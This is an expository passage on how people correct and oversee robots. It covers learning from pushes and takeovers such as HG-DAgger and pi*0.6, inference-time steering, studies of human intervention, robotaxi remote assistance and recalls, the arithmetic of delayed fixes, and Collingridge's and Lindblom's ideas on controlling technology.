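The length weight has changed too, although the person cared only about height. The lower path happened to be longer, and the formula treats both differences as intended. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. They note that people often push a robot imprecisely, and they refined the method to reduce the problem.

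Bajcsy and her co-authors tested the original version with ten people from the Berkeley campus, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup while tilting it, holding it too high or passing it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it with as little pushing as possible. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control alone. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and ended up closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it easier to predict.

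The test conditions favored the method. The researchers chose the objective and showed it to the participants beforehand, and the robot had only two features to consider, one of which was always the relevant one. If no feature measures dripping, the robot cannot learn from a person who pushes its arm away because it is dripping on paperwork. Bajcsy and colleagues also left open how and when the learned weights should carry over to another task, so a designer has to decide whether the robot keeps them after it has finished moving the mug.

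### Learning from takeovers

Weighted features suit objectives that engineers can write down. When engineers cannot write the objective down, a robot can learn its policy by copying human demonstrations, which is called behavioural cloning. Small errors compound with this method. For example, a car that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches positions the demonstrator never visited, so it has no example of how to get back and drifts further.

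DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011, runs a partly trained policy and has an expert indicate the right action in each situation it reaches. The policy then retrains on all the data collected so far. At every time step, the robot carries out either the expert's action or its own, chosen at random, and the probability of choosing the expert's action falls from round to round.

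This works better with a computer as the expert than with a person. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time feels something like a lag in the controls and may overcorrect, which degrades the training examples. In *HG-DAgger* ("HG" stands for human-gated), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) therefore let the human decide when to switch control. The policy drives until the expert judges that the situation is unsafe. The expert then takes sole control and hands it back once the car is safe again. The system records only what the expert did during these recoveries, adds it to the earlier data and retrains the policy before the next round.

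Researchers tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded expert actions, and the training plan added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Over comparable stretches of test driving, the behavioural cloning policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy stayed on the road and had no collisions. The team cautioned that it had too little driving data to draw strong statistical conclusions from these differences.

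HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to create a warning signal. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the differences between their outputs measure its uncertainty. The software records this uncertainty each time the expert takes over, and averages the last quarter of the recorded values to set a threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started from positions below the threshold than from positions above it. Kelly and colleagues suggested that a finished system could switch to a more cautious controller when uncertainty exceeds the threshold, which would extend the expert's judgement to times when no expert is watching.

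### What systems do in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems still learn from takeovers, but also from whether each attempt succeeded. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained a general-purpose robot model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

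The robot first attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. A second model then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to grade each movement by whether it brought success closer than expected. The policy retrains on all the data, good and bad, with each movement tagged positive or negative. Human corrections always get the positive tag, whatever grade the second model would have given them. In use, the robot runs with the tag set to positive.

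| Task | Training attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 on four robots, no takeovers | Success above 90% after the first round; 50% more items an hour after both |
| Assembling packaging boxes | 600 unaided and 360 with takeovers | About 90% success at folding and at labelling within ten minutes; twice the output |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, no takeovers | 97% success |

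Training on the robot's own attempts also more than doubled hourly output for espresso and for a mixed basket of laundry, and roughly halved failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Both tasks are much harder than moving a cup, and the robot succeeds often enough to do some real work.

The two laundry tasks in the table improved without any takeovers. In the collar task, people placed the shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly, and failure labels were enough to correct the error. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and it does little to improve finer points such as speed. Much of the influence over the robot's behavior has therefore moved from the person at the controls to whoever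 defines success, since a robot can score 97% and still block the aisle if the rating form does not mention it.

Physical Intelligence's method also works in batches, with each round collecting data, retraining and redeploying. Each round starts from the general model, because repeatedly retraining the latest version could make the behaviour drift. Output on the box task fell after the first round, then doubled after the second, so a deployer who checked only after the first round might conclude that the correction had failed.

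*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe to humanoid robots in shops, using a robot model with a different architecture. It again mixes unaided attempts, demonstrations and human corrections, and it also treats every correction as good. That assumption is reasonable if a trained operator makes the corrections, but it would be riskier if the robot learned from anyone in the shop.

### Steering a robot without retraining it

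Retraining a robot is excessive when a person only wants it to choose the other bowl. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) from MIT and NVIDIA looked for ways to redirect a trained robot on the spot without changing its policy. A user can click on an object in the camera image, sketch a path, or push the arm. MIT EECS's *Robotic helper making mistakes* gives the example of a robot whose gripper just misses a soapy bowl in the sink.

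The policy is a diffusion policy, which starts from a random path and refines it in many small steps until it resembles the movements in its training data. Clicking on a bowl gives the software a position in space, so it can measure how far any candidate path is from that position.

The simplest way to use this distance is to generate a batch of paths and pick the closest, but this fails if none of them goes near the bowl. Guided diffusion steers the path towards the bowl at every cleaning step, but the resulting compromise between the user's wish and the robot's training can be unlike anything the robot has learned to do. The team's preferred method, stochastic sampling, repeats the cleaning several times at each noise level before moving on. This favours paths that are close to what the user wants and plausible given the training data.

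In a toy kitchen, a robot was trained on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. Users watched the robot begin one action and tried to switch it to another.

| Method | Did what the user wanted | Carried out a valid action successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
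| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to get the robot to attempt the right thing, but it produced fewer useful results than not intervening. The push often moved the arm into a position that no demonstration had covered, and the policy could not continue from there. HG-DAgger avoids this problem by keeping the expert in control until the robot reaches a position from which the policy can continue.

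Even with the best steering method, the robot failed more often than it did unsteered. The amount of steering also matters. In a simulated block-stacking test, full guidance got the robot to the intended block, but only 15% of attempts were both correct and successful. Switching the guidance off halfway through the cleaning steps raised this to 67%. Wang and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA acknowledge that their sampling takes a lot of computation, and they had not yet run a proper user study.

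Two methods combine a person's input with the policy that controls the robot. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) applies to robots that generate movements one discrete unit at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. It inserts a few units derived from the user's input and lets the policy complete the sequence. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a separate module turns an occasional human hint into a rough draft of the movement, which the policy then refines. A setting determines how closely the result follows the draft.

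None of this steering lasts, so a user who wants the blue bowl every morning must ask for it each time. That is sometimes an advantage, since a mistaken click affects only one choice of bowl. If the preference should last, someone can save the steered movements and train the robot on them. *RoboPrompt* notes that recorded interventions can be used in methods such as HG-DAgger.

### When people choose to intervene

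All these methods depend on people stepping in at the right moments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so in a Yale study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and guided it by hand whenever they thought it necessary. Half supervised a competent robot that would have succeeded unaided in 75% of attempts, and half supervised an incompetent one that would have succeeded in 25%.

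Each participant also saw one of three types of robot motion, which gave six groups of ten. *Predictable* motion follows the short, efficient path a planner produces by default. *Legible* motion exaggerates its direction early on so that an observer can guess the target, and *illegible* motion first heads towards the wrong hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the robot followed a fixed script and everyone received the full payment.

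Participants corrected a competent robot earlier than an incompetent one, although the team had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it late. With legible motion, they stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average for the competent robot, with 16% of its path left, and after 14.8 seconds for the incompetent one, with 4% left. Participants missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and 3% with the competent one. They made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the competent robot's good trials and 2% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

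The published figures are inconsistent, however. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11% of those, about five failures went uncorrected, alongside about 16 successes, so failures should make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the paper reports 4%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, but the paper reports 7%. Swapping the "high" and "low" labels throughout would make the figures fairly consistent. It would also reverse the finding and support the team's original prediction that people overtrust a competent robot. A labelling error is only one possible explanation, but that possibility is a good reason not to rely on the direction of the effect.

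Either way, people do not judge perfectly when a correction is necessary, and their errors depend on how good the robot has seemed so far. These findings undermine the common assumptions in learning methods that people intervene at a stable threshold and can tell in time whether the robot will fail. A third assumption, that people trade effort against precision, had more support. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the link was weak, and weaker still for an incompetent robot with legible motion.

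The damage depends on how a method treats the absence of a correction. If it counts as approval, every missed correction trains the robot to treat a failure as acceptable. An unnecessary correction is less harmful because it still demonstrates a right way to do the task. HG-DAgger learns nothing from the absence of a correction, but its doubt threshold is based on when people took over, so the threshold would shift if they waited longer to take over from one robot than another. Physical Intelligence's approach is partly protected because a failed attempt is labeled as a failure even if nobody intervened.

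Wang and colleagues at Yale also treated each trial as independent in some of their statistical tests, although corrections from the same person are probably similar. This may have made the timing results seem more certain than they are.

### Remote assistance in robotaxi fleets

The people who help robotaxis usually work in an office. When a car's software cannot confidently resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane or unexpected roadworks, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and replies. The request is often a multiple-choice question, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. The software can use the answer or reject it. Waymo (2024), the largest American operator, compares this to phoning a friend. Its cars keep processing sensor data while they wait, and most such situations resolve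 themselves before help arrives.

Remote assistants usually only advise the car, but Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla is an exception among the seven companies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Markey's office.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. They include a team based only in the United States that handles collisions and works with emergency services. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that the fleet has 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each assistant on duty, and that roughly half of the assistants are in the Philippines. Those assistants need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, so some may be advising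 cars on roads they have never driven.

There are 43 cars for each assistant, so the assistants cannot be driving them all. This ratio does not show how often the cars need help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that figure. If each request took a minute, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, which puts a rough upper limit of 1.4 requests an hour on each car in the fleet.

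The published response figures measure only how long a signal takes to travel. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. These figures leave out the time a person needs to notice the request, understand the scene and choose an answer, which is probably much longer.

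Queues can add further delay. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation first. A company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society said that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog and delayed some responses. Some robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. Staffing that is sufficient when cars get stuck one at a time can be too low when a single event leaves hundreds needing help at once.

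The companies all told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The software can check an answer against its sensor data, but it requested help because that data was inconclusive.

### Who can correct, and who lives with the result

Only people who are present or whose job it is can correct a robot in real time. HG-DAgger needs an expert driver at the controls, Physical Intelligence uses trained operators, and a robotaxi sends requests for help to company staff. A cyclist who can see why the car is stuck has no way to respond. At night or on a quiet ward, there may be nobody to correct the robot, as happened when a humanoid at a university front desk overheated for hours.

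People who are present may still not be paying attention. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable wherever the human cannot quickly recognise danger and react. The Yale participants had a strong incentive to concentrate because they expected their pay to depend on their results, but they still missed corrections. They missed fewer in the second half of the session than in the first, which suggests that growing familiarity with the robot helped them more than boredom hindered them. Staying attentive is much harder over a full shift beside a robot that fails once a week. As robots improve, their supervisors get less practice at correcting them and have less reason to watch.

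Finally, a correction can suit the person who makes it but harm someone else. For example, a nurse might keep steering a delivery robot towards the left-hand wall to keep her office door clear. If the robot learned from this, it would pass close to patients who use the handrail on that side. The patients would have no part in the correction and might never find out why the route had changed.

The learning methods have no good way to handle such conflicts. The formula for learning from a push assumes one true set of weights. If a colleague pushes the mug from the lower path back up to the original one, the height weight goes from −0.6 back to 0 and the length weight from −0.95 back to −1, so the robot follows whoever pushed it last. Separate weights for each user would solve this for a mug on someone's own desk, but not for a corridor, where everyone shares the same route. Systems that tag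 every correction as good have a similar problem on a larger scale, because a manufacturer may send the retrained policy to robots in buildings where nobody made or wanted the correction.

Batch retraining delays a correction's wider effect, which gives someone time to review what the robot is about to learn. The supervised stage that van Lier and colleagues propose, in which an organisation's stakeholders decide which learned behaviours to keep, would fit there. For the corridor, the review would need to include someone representing the patients, since they are the least likely to have been operating the robot.

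## How delay changes what feedback can do

Delaying a correction gives people time to review it, but the robots keep making the same mistake until they receive it. How much the delay matters depends on how many robots there are, how often they encounter the situation they handle badly, and how much harm each failure does.

### Fast and slow feedback compared

In the fastest kind of training, the robot's policy changes while the trainer is still watching. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated drone to land on a small pad. A person demonstrated some landings, then took over whenever the drone went wrong, as in HG-DAgger. But the software updated the policy immediately instead of between rounds. Training took minutes and needed, on average, 32% less data than training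 on demonstrations alone to reach the same performance.

Institutional feedback passes through managers, regulators, courts or legislatures before any robot changes.

| | Real-time training | Institutional feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | Days at best, often months or years |
| Who speaks | Someone watching the robot, usually trained | Anyone who can reach a complaints desk, regulator or court |
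| Form of the signal | A push, a takeover or a rating | Complaints, statistics, orders and fines |
| How people identify the cause | The trainer points to the moment when something went wrong | Engineers and investigators compare logs and many incidents |
| How many robots change | One, until the manufacturer copies the policy to others | A fleet, or every robot of that kind |
| How to reverse it | Restore the earlier policy, if somebody saved it | Reinstall old software; for a permit or law, start a new procedure |

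When someone takes over from a robot, the software records what the robot sensed at that moment, which gives the correction its context. But some faults only become apparent when they recur. Suppose a delivery robot waits for a minute at the foot of a wheelchair ramp ten times a day. Each wait looks harmless, so a trainer would have little reason to take over. A resident who uses the ramp can describe the pattern in a letter, but somebody then has to work out which part of the software causes it.

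Mistaken feedback also does more damage when it reaches more robots. A faulty software release can affect thousands of cars, whereas the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), sent one car past a school bus.

Several channels lie between these extremes:

| Timescale | Channel | What it can change |
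|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Emergency stop, push or remote assistant's answer | What one robot does next |
| Minutes to hours | Real-time training; a map edit by the deployer's engineer | One robot's policy, or the routes at one site |
| Days | A restriction on a fleet | Where and when its robots may run |
| Weeks | Retraining or a software fix | The policy of every robot that receives it |
| Months | An investigation, permit review or software recall (a formal safety remedy carried out by changing software) | What the manufacturer must fix or prove |
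| Years | Court rulings, technical standards and legislation | What all manufacturers must do |

These times are typical, but an authority can act faster when it sees an immediate danger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within two weeks of new incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

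### Where the time goes

The total delay has six parts, one for each stage of the correction loop:

total delay = time to detect + report + diagnose + decide + install + verify

Wireless updates have shortened installation, but this helps little if a porter's complaint takes a month to reach an engineer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, publishes recall reports that date some stages of a correction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a software fix and another 18 to install it in every car. Installation took almost a third of the 56 days, even though no car had to go to a garage, because Waymo validated the fix and then released it in steps.

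The delay may have begun before the first known incident. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Checking whether a fix worked can take longer than making it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA was still asking whether the fix had worked a year later, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix.

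### What waiting costs

The number of failures to expect before a fix is:

expected failures = fleet size × encounters per robot per day × failure rate × days of delay

An encounter is one time a robot meets the situation that can trigger the fault, such as a stopped school bus. The days run from the fault's first appearance until a working fix is in place. Verifying a fix adds days only if the fix doesn't work.

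Take a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each of which meets 0.5 school buses a day and handles one in 10,000 of them wrongly. The fleet has 1,500 encounters and 0.15 failures a day. Over 60 days:

3,000 × 0.5 × 1/10,000 × 60 = 9 failures

Nine is an average. If failures occur independently, a real fleet would have between 4 and 15 about 95% of the time.

People can reduce any of the four terms, most of them without new software. An operator can withdraw some vehicles or keep them away from the situation. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils were being picked up and dropped off, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official to the company (Topka, 2025). If the hypothetical operator stops driving during those hours from day 10, and they account for 80% of encounters, it can expect 1.5 failures in the first ten days and 1.5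 in the remaining 50, for a total of 3 instead of 9.

Restrictions are much quicker than repairs. Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after seven of its cars entered construction lanes in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software remedy took about six weeks to reach every car.

The formula gives every failure the same weight, even though nine blocked corridors are a nuisance and nine cars driving past children getting off a bus could kill someone. For serious faults, a better estimate would multiply each failure by its likely harm.

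### How long it takes to know that a fix has worked

After a repair, the absence of failures is at first only weak evidence that it worked. Surgeons have the same difficulty when they report a run of operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* of a formula now known as the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30.

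The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no failures by luck. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A checker therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

| With 0.5 encounters per robot per day | 3,000 vehicles | 30 robots |
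|---|---|---|
| Encounters a day | 1,500 | 15 |
| Average wait for the first failure, at one in 10,000 | About a week | About 22 months |
| Expected failures in 60 days | 9 | 0.09 |
| Time to reach 30,000 encounters | 20 days | 2,000 days |
| Expected failures in those 30,000 if the fix does nothing | 3 | 3 |

Two thousand days is about five and a half years, by which time the hospital or café may well have replaced the robots. The small fleet does far less harm each day, but its owner may not notice the fault for nearly two years. If the fix does nothing, it takes the same number of failures to find that out in both fleets, but the large fleet reaches that number sooner.

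Even a good fix can fail this test. If it cut the failure rate tenfold, to one in 100,000 encounters, the chance of at least one failure in 30,000 encounters would still be about 26%. A test designed in advance to allow one failure would need about 47,000 encounters, which would take the large fleet 32 days.

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, which is doubtful for robots that share software. If the layout of one bus stop confuses one car, it will probably confuse every car that passes. Thirty thousand encounters at 200 familiar stops therefore provide much less evidence than the same number spread across many cities. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If half go unnoticed, the large fleet needs 60,000 encounters and 40 days.

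Conditions must also stay the same, because twenty clean days in June are little evidence about dark mornings in December. A manufacturer that releases new software every week gets only 10,500 encounters with each version, enough to put the rate below about one in 3,500. It could combine results from several versions if the updates did not affect how its vehicles behave around school buses, but this is hard to know. The recall report says that Waymo's fault appeared only after a release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

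Targeted testing can greatly reduce the number of encounters needed. Suppose engineers find that the hypothetical fault occurs only when low sun shines behind the bus, which happens in 1% of encounters. To keep the overall failure rate below one in 10,000, the rate in low sun has to be below one in 100. By the rule of three, 300 staged encounters in low sun without a failure would be enough, and a fleet of 30 robots could complete them in a day at ten per robot.

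This saving depends on engineers diagnosing the fault correctly. If the fault also occurs in rain, the 300 trials don't test for that. Staged tests are good for checking whether a fix solves a problem engineers already understand, but normal use is still needed to find other problems. People who know the setting can help choose the tests. For example, Waymo and the Austin school district collected data together on buses' light patterns, according to a company statement in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026).

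### Why late corrections can miss

A person adjusting a shower with a long pipe tends to turn the tap too far because the water arriving now reflects a setting from several seconds ago. Similarly, Goecks and colleagues note that long delays between a trainer's feedback and its effect can make a system unstable, and that the trainer has to keep correcting for longer before seeing any change.

Slow institutional feedback can overshoot in the same way. For example, a hospital's robot might pass people at a distance of 30 cm when staff would be comfortable with 60 cm. Each week that staff complain, an engineer orders the distance increased by another 10 cm, and each order takes three weeks to reach the robot.

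| Week | Distance | Complaint and new order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 30 cm | Yes, each week |
| 3 | 40 cm | Yes |
| 4 | 50 cm | Yes |
| 5 | 60 cm | No |
| 6 | 70 cm | No |
| 7 | 80 cm | No |

The distance is right in week 5, but two orders have yet to take effect. By week 7 the robot may keep too much distance to get past a trolley, and staff will start complaining that it blocks the corridor. Waiting for each order to take effect before issuing the next would prevent this, but reaching 60 cm would take nine weeks. The best solution is a more precise complaint. If staff say "twice as far away" instead of "too close", one order is enough and the distance is right after three weeks.

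Late feedback may also concern behaviour that no longer exists. A complaint made in March can reach the manufacturer in May, after two software updates, and an engineer who acts on it might add a second fix for a fault that an update has already corrected. People also adapt, so ward staff may have moved their trolleys by the time the robot learns to steer round them. To avoid both problems, the deployer can attach the software version and the date to every report, and someone can check that the fault still occurs before changing anything.

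Later changes to a robot make it harder to judge whether a slow correction worked. Waymo said in a statement carried by The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March 2026 and had made significant improvements to how its cars behave around school buses. An investigator assessing the 2025 fix has to separate its effect from that of any later changes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the same problem exists for technologies as a whole. Control is easiest when people know least about a technology's effects, and by the time they know more, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

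The 30-robot fleet illustrates the first half of the dilemma. Its owner could withdraw it in an afternoon, but would need years to learn about a one-in-10,000 fault. A fleet of 3,000 would reveal the fault in about a week, but by then the company has customers, staff and investors who depend on the fleet. Staged introduction, which van de Poel recommends, limits the harm from common faults, but the early stages are too small to reveal rare ones.

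Software updates only partly resolve the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, even though a company can change thousands of robots overnight. Collingridge distinguished *corrigibility*, the ease with which people can correct a particular error, from *controllability*, which concerns how well, cheaply and quickly society can influence the direction of a technology. A robot fleet can be highly corrigible and still hard to control. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its lifts for delivery robots and cut its portering staff can get a bad route fixed in a day, but it can no longer easily decide to stop using robots.

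*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, as well as technical competence, as parts of the capacity to control. A council might have the legal power to remove delivery robots from its pavements but no longer have the votes to do so once thousands of residents use them.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies with a short *response time*, the time needed to discover and remedy a mistake, and a low *control cost*, the cost of applying the remedy. He was suspicious of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A hospital following this advice would favour a one-year lease over a purchase and robots that use ordinary corridors over robots that need their own. It would also keep enough porters to carry the medicines if it had to withdraw the robots.

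Keeping such alternatives open costs money every year, and most years the hospital will not need them. They are probably worth paying for when a failure would leave patients without medicines, and much less so for a robot that carries menus. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could gain influence over it. He thought learning by trial and error required interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Those vetoes would again let one objector decide for everyone, and would lengthen the response time he wanted to shorten.

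### The case for small steps

Collingridge drew heavily on the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", Lindblom (1959) argued that officials know too little about society to predict the results of their policies, so they should expect to achieve only part of what they hope for and to cause some unwanted effects. He wrote that public policy is "made and re-made endlessly". He favoured a succession of small changes, now called incrementalism, for four reasons. Officials can learn from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. They can avoid large changes that depend on predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. They can use each new step to test the predictions behind the last one. And they can often undo an error fairly quickly.

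Small steps also reduce what a decision-maker has to understand. Lindblom noted that an official choosing between similar options needs to know only how their consequences differ. A hospital deciding whether to close a corridor to its robot for one hour or two can close it for one hour and count the blockages, without needing a theory of how robots affect nursing.

His third reason depends on being able to measure the effect of one step before taking the next. A week or two is enough for the blocked corridor, because the robot was failing every morning. But a company that adjusts its software every week will never learn from its own fleet whether a given adjustment fixed a one-in-10,000 fault. Rare and serious faults therefore call for fewer changes, more staged tests and longer observation.

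A series of small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody chose. A council that allows ten more robots every month can reach 500 without ever deciding whether 500 is acceptable. According to Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015), incrementalism has almost disappeared as a full strategy, although Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. Its parts, such as searching close to the current solution and adapting it repeatedly, are thriving in computer science and operations research, often combined with the kind of optimisation that Lindblom's opponents favoured. Retraining robots in rounds is an example of this mixture.

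### When to act at once and when to deliberate

Fast updates shorten people's exposure to a fault, while slow ones leave time for testing and consultation. Suppose the hypothetical company can install its school bus fix on day 10 without testing it, or on day 60 after testing it and talking to schools. Installing it early avoids 7.5 failures over those 50 days, but a rushed update may contain a new fault. A new fault that caused 1.5 failures a day and took 60 days to remove would cause 90 failures. If the chance of such a fault is above about 8%, waiting does less harm on average, assuming that the tests would catch the fault and that both kinds of failure are equally bad.

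If the company also stops driving at pick-up and drop-off times, waiting leads to only 1.5 failures over the 50 days, so it is worth waiting even if the chance of a new fault is as low as 2%. A quick restriction thus makes a slow repair acceptable, as long as passengers can do without the service for a few hours a day.

Delay can also improve the feedback. Goecks and colleagues describe earlier work on drones in which people gave corrections after each flight, using slowed-down video to judge more accurately. Institutions benefit from delay in the same way, since an investigator with six months and the full logs will usually understand a crash better than a witness did on the day.

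How quickly someone should be able to act depends on how much harm builds up while they wait and how much harm a mistaken correction could do before anyone reversed it. When a cart is about to roll over someone's foot, even two seconds is too long to wait, and a mistaken stop would only delay a delivery, so anyone beside the robot should be able to stop it without asking permission. The exception is a robot that is dangerous when stationary, such as a robotaxi on a railway crossing, where somebody also needs the authority to get it moved just as quickly.

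Stopping a whole fleet is a bigger decision, because it can strand passengers or leave wards without supplies, but it cannot wait for a consultation if people are at risk. The operator's safety staff should have the authority to restrict the fleet within hours. The public body that issues the permit should have the same authority, in case the operator is reluctant. Whichever of them restricts the fleet should have to explain the decision soon afterwards.

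A restriction should take longer to lift than to impose, because keeping it in place mainly means lost service, while lifting it too early exposes people to the same danger again. California's order against Waymo, for example, stays in force until the company demonstrates an effective correction. However, cars that stay off freeways gain no experience driving on them. To address this, Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News.

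Some questions need deliberation from the start, such as how close a robot may pass to patients, which streets it may use and whose convenience it should put first. These questions are about what people want, so nobody can settle them by reading logs. Waiting a few weeks for an answer usually does little harm, and the answer may affect how every robot in the building or city behaves. Steps that are hard to undo also need deliberation first, such as rebuilding a ward around robots or cutting the staff who could replace them. If a danger forces someone to settle such a question overnight, the decision should be temporary and have a fixed review date, because the people it affects will not have had a chance to speak.

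## Feedback from workers, patients and carers where robots are used

In a ward, gym or care home, staff and patients see what a robot does badly in one session, and someone may correct it before the next. Many everyday faults don't require an emergency stop or a regulator.

### Teaching a robot in its workplace

Researchers often ask teachers or therapists what a robot should do, then leave engineers to program it. In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) object that much of what these professionals know is intuitive, so they struggle to turn it into rules for an engineer. Their method, whose name stands for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, has the professional teach the robot on the job. It has five steps:

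1. *Problem definition.* Researchers observe the workplace and talk to the people there.
2. *Interaction design.* Researchers and professionals agree on what the robot will do, choose a robot, and decide how closely the professional will supervise it in the long run.
3. *System specification.* Together they list the actions the robot can take and the information it will act on, and design the screen for teaching it.
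4. *Technical implementation.* Engineers build a system that the professional can teach, instead of a finished behaviour.
5. *Deployment.* The professional teaches the robot while it works with the people it is meant for.

At first, the professional uses a tablet to choose every action the robot takes. The software learns from these choices and begins to suggest actions, which the professional can accept, reject or allow to run after a short delay. The suggestions help the professional judge what the robot would do alone and when to let it act alone. If the work changes, the professional can resume teaching.

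The method builds on two earlier deployments. For *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) took a small humanoid robot into schools, where 75 children aged eight to ten played a game about food chains. While 25 of the children played, a psychologist taught the robot when to give hints and encouragement. Another 25 played with the robot after this training, when it was working without her. For the last 25, the robot only gave instructions at the start.

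The psychologist adapted her teaching as she went. She gave children more help with what a dragonfly eats when she noticed they had trouble working it out. Towards the end, she made more use of actions that the robot rarely suggested. When working alone, the robot reproduced some of her timing, such as congratulating a child about two seconds after an animal had eaten. *LEADOR* describes the frequency of the robot's actions as similar to hers, but Senft and colleagues had reported strong evidence of a difference for four of the five types of action they compared.

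The second deployment gave a professional much more say in the design. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, spent 12.5 hours over six sessions designing a robot running coach with a fitness instructor. He helped decide what information the robot would use and wrote its lines. Ten people then took part in a 27-session beginners' programme at a university gym. Of their 232 sessions, the instructor taught the robot in 151 and let it coach alone in 32. In the other 49, it followed fixed rules based on his advice. The taught robot behaved better than the one with fixed rules, according to *LEADOR*.

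As the runs grew longer, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. Engineers added an instruction to walk, and he taught the robot how to coach the cool-down before it began working alone. He needed the engineers because teaching only affects how the robot chooses among the actions they have built.

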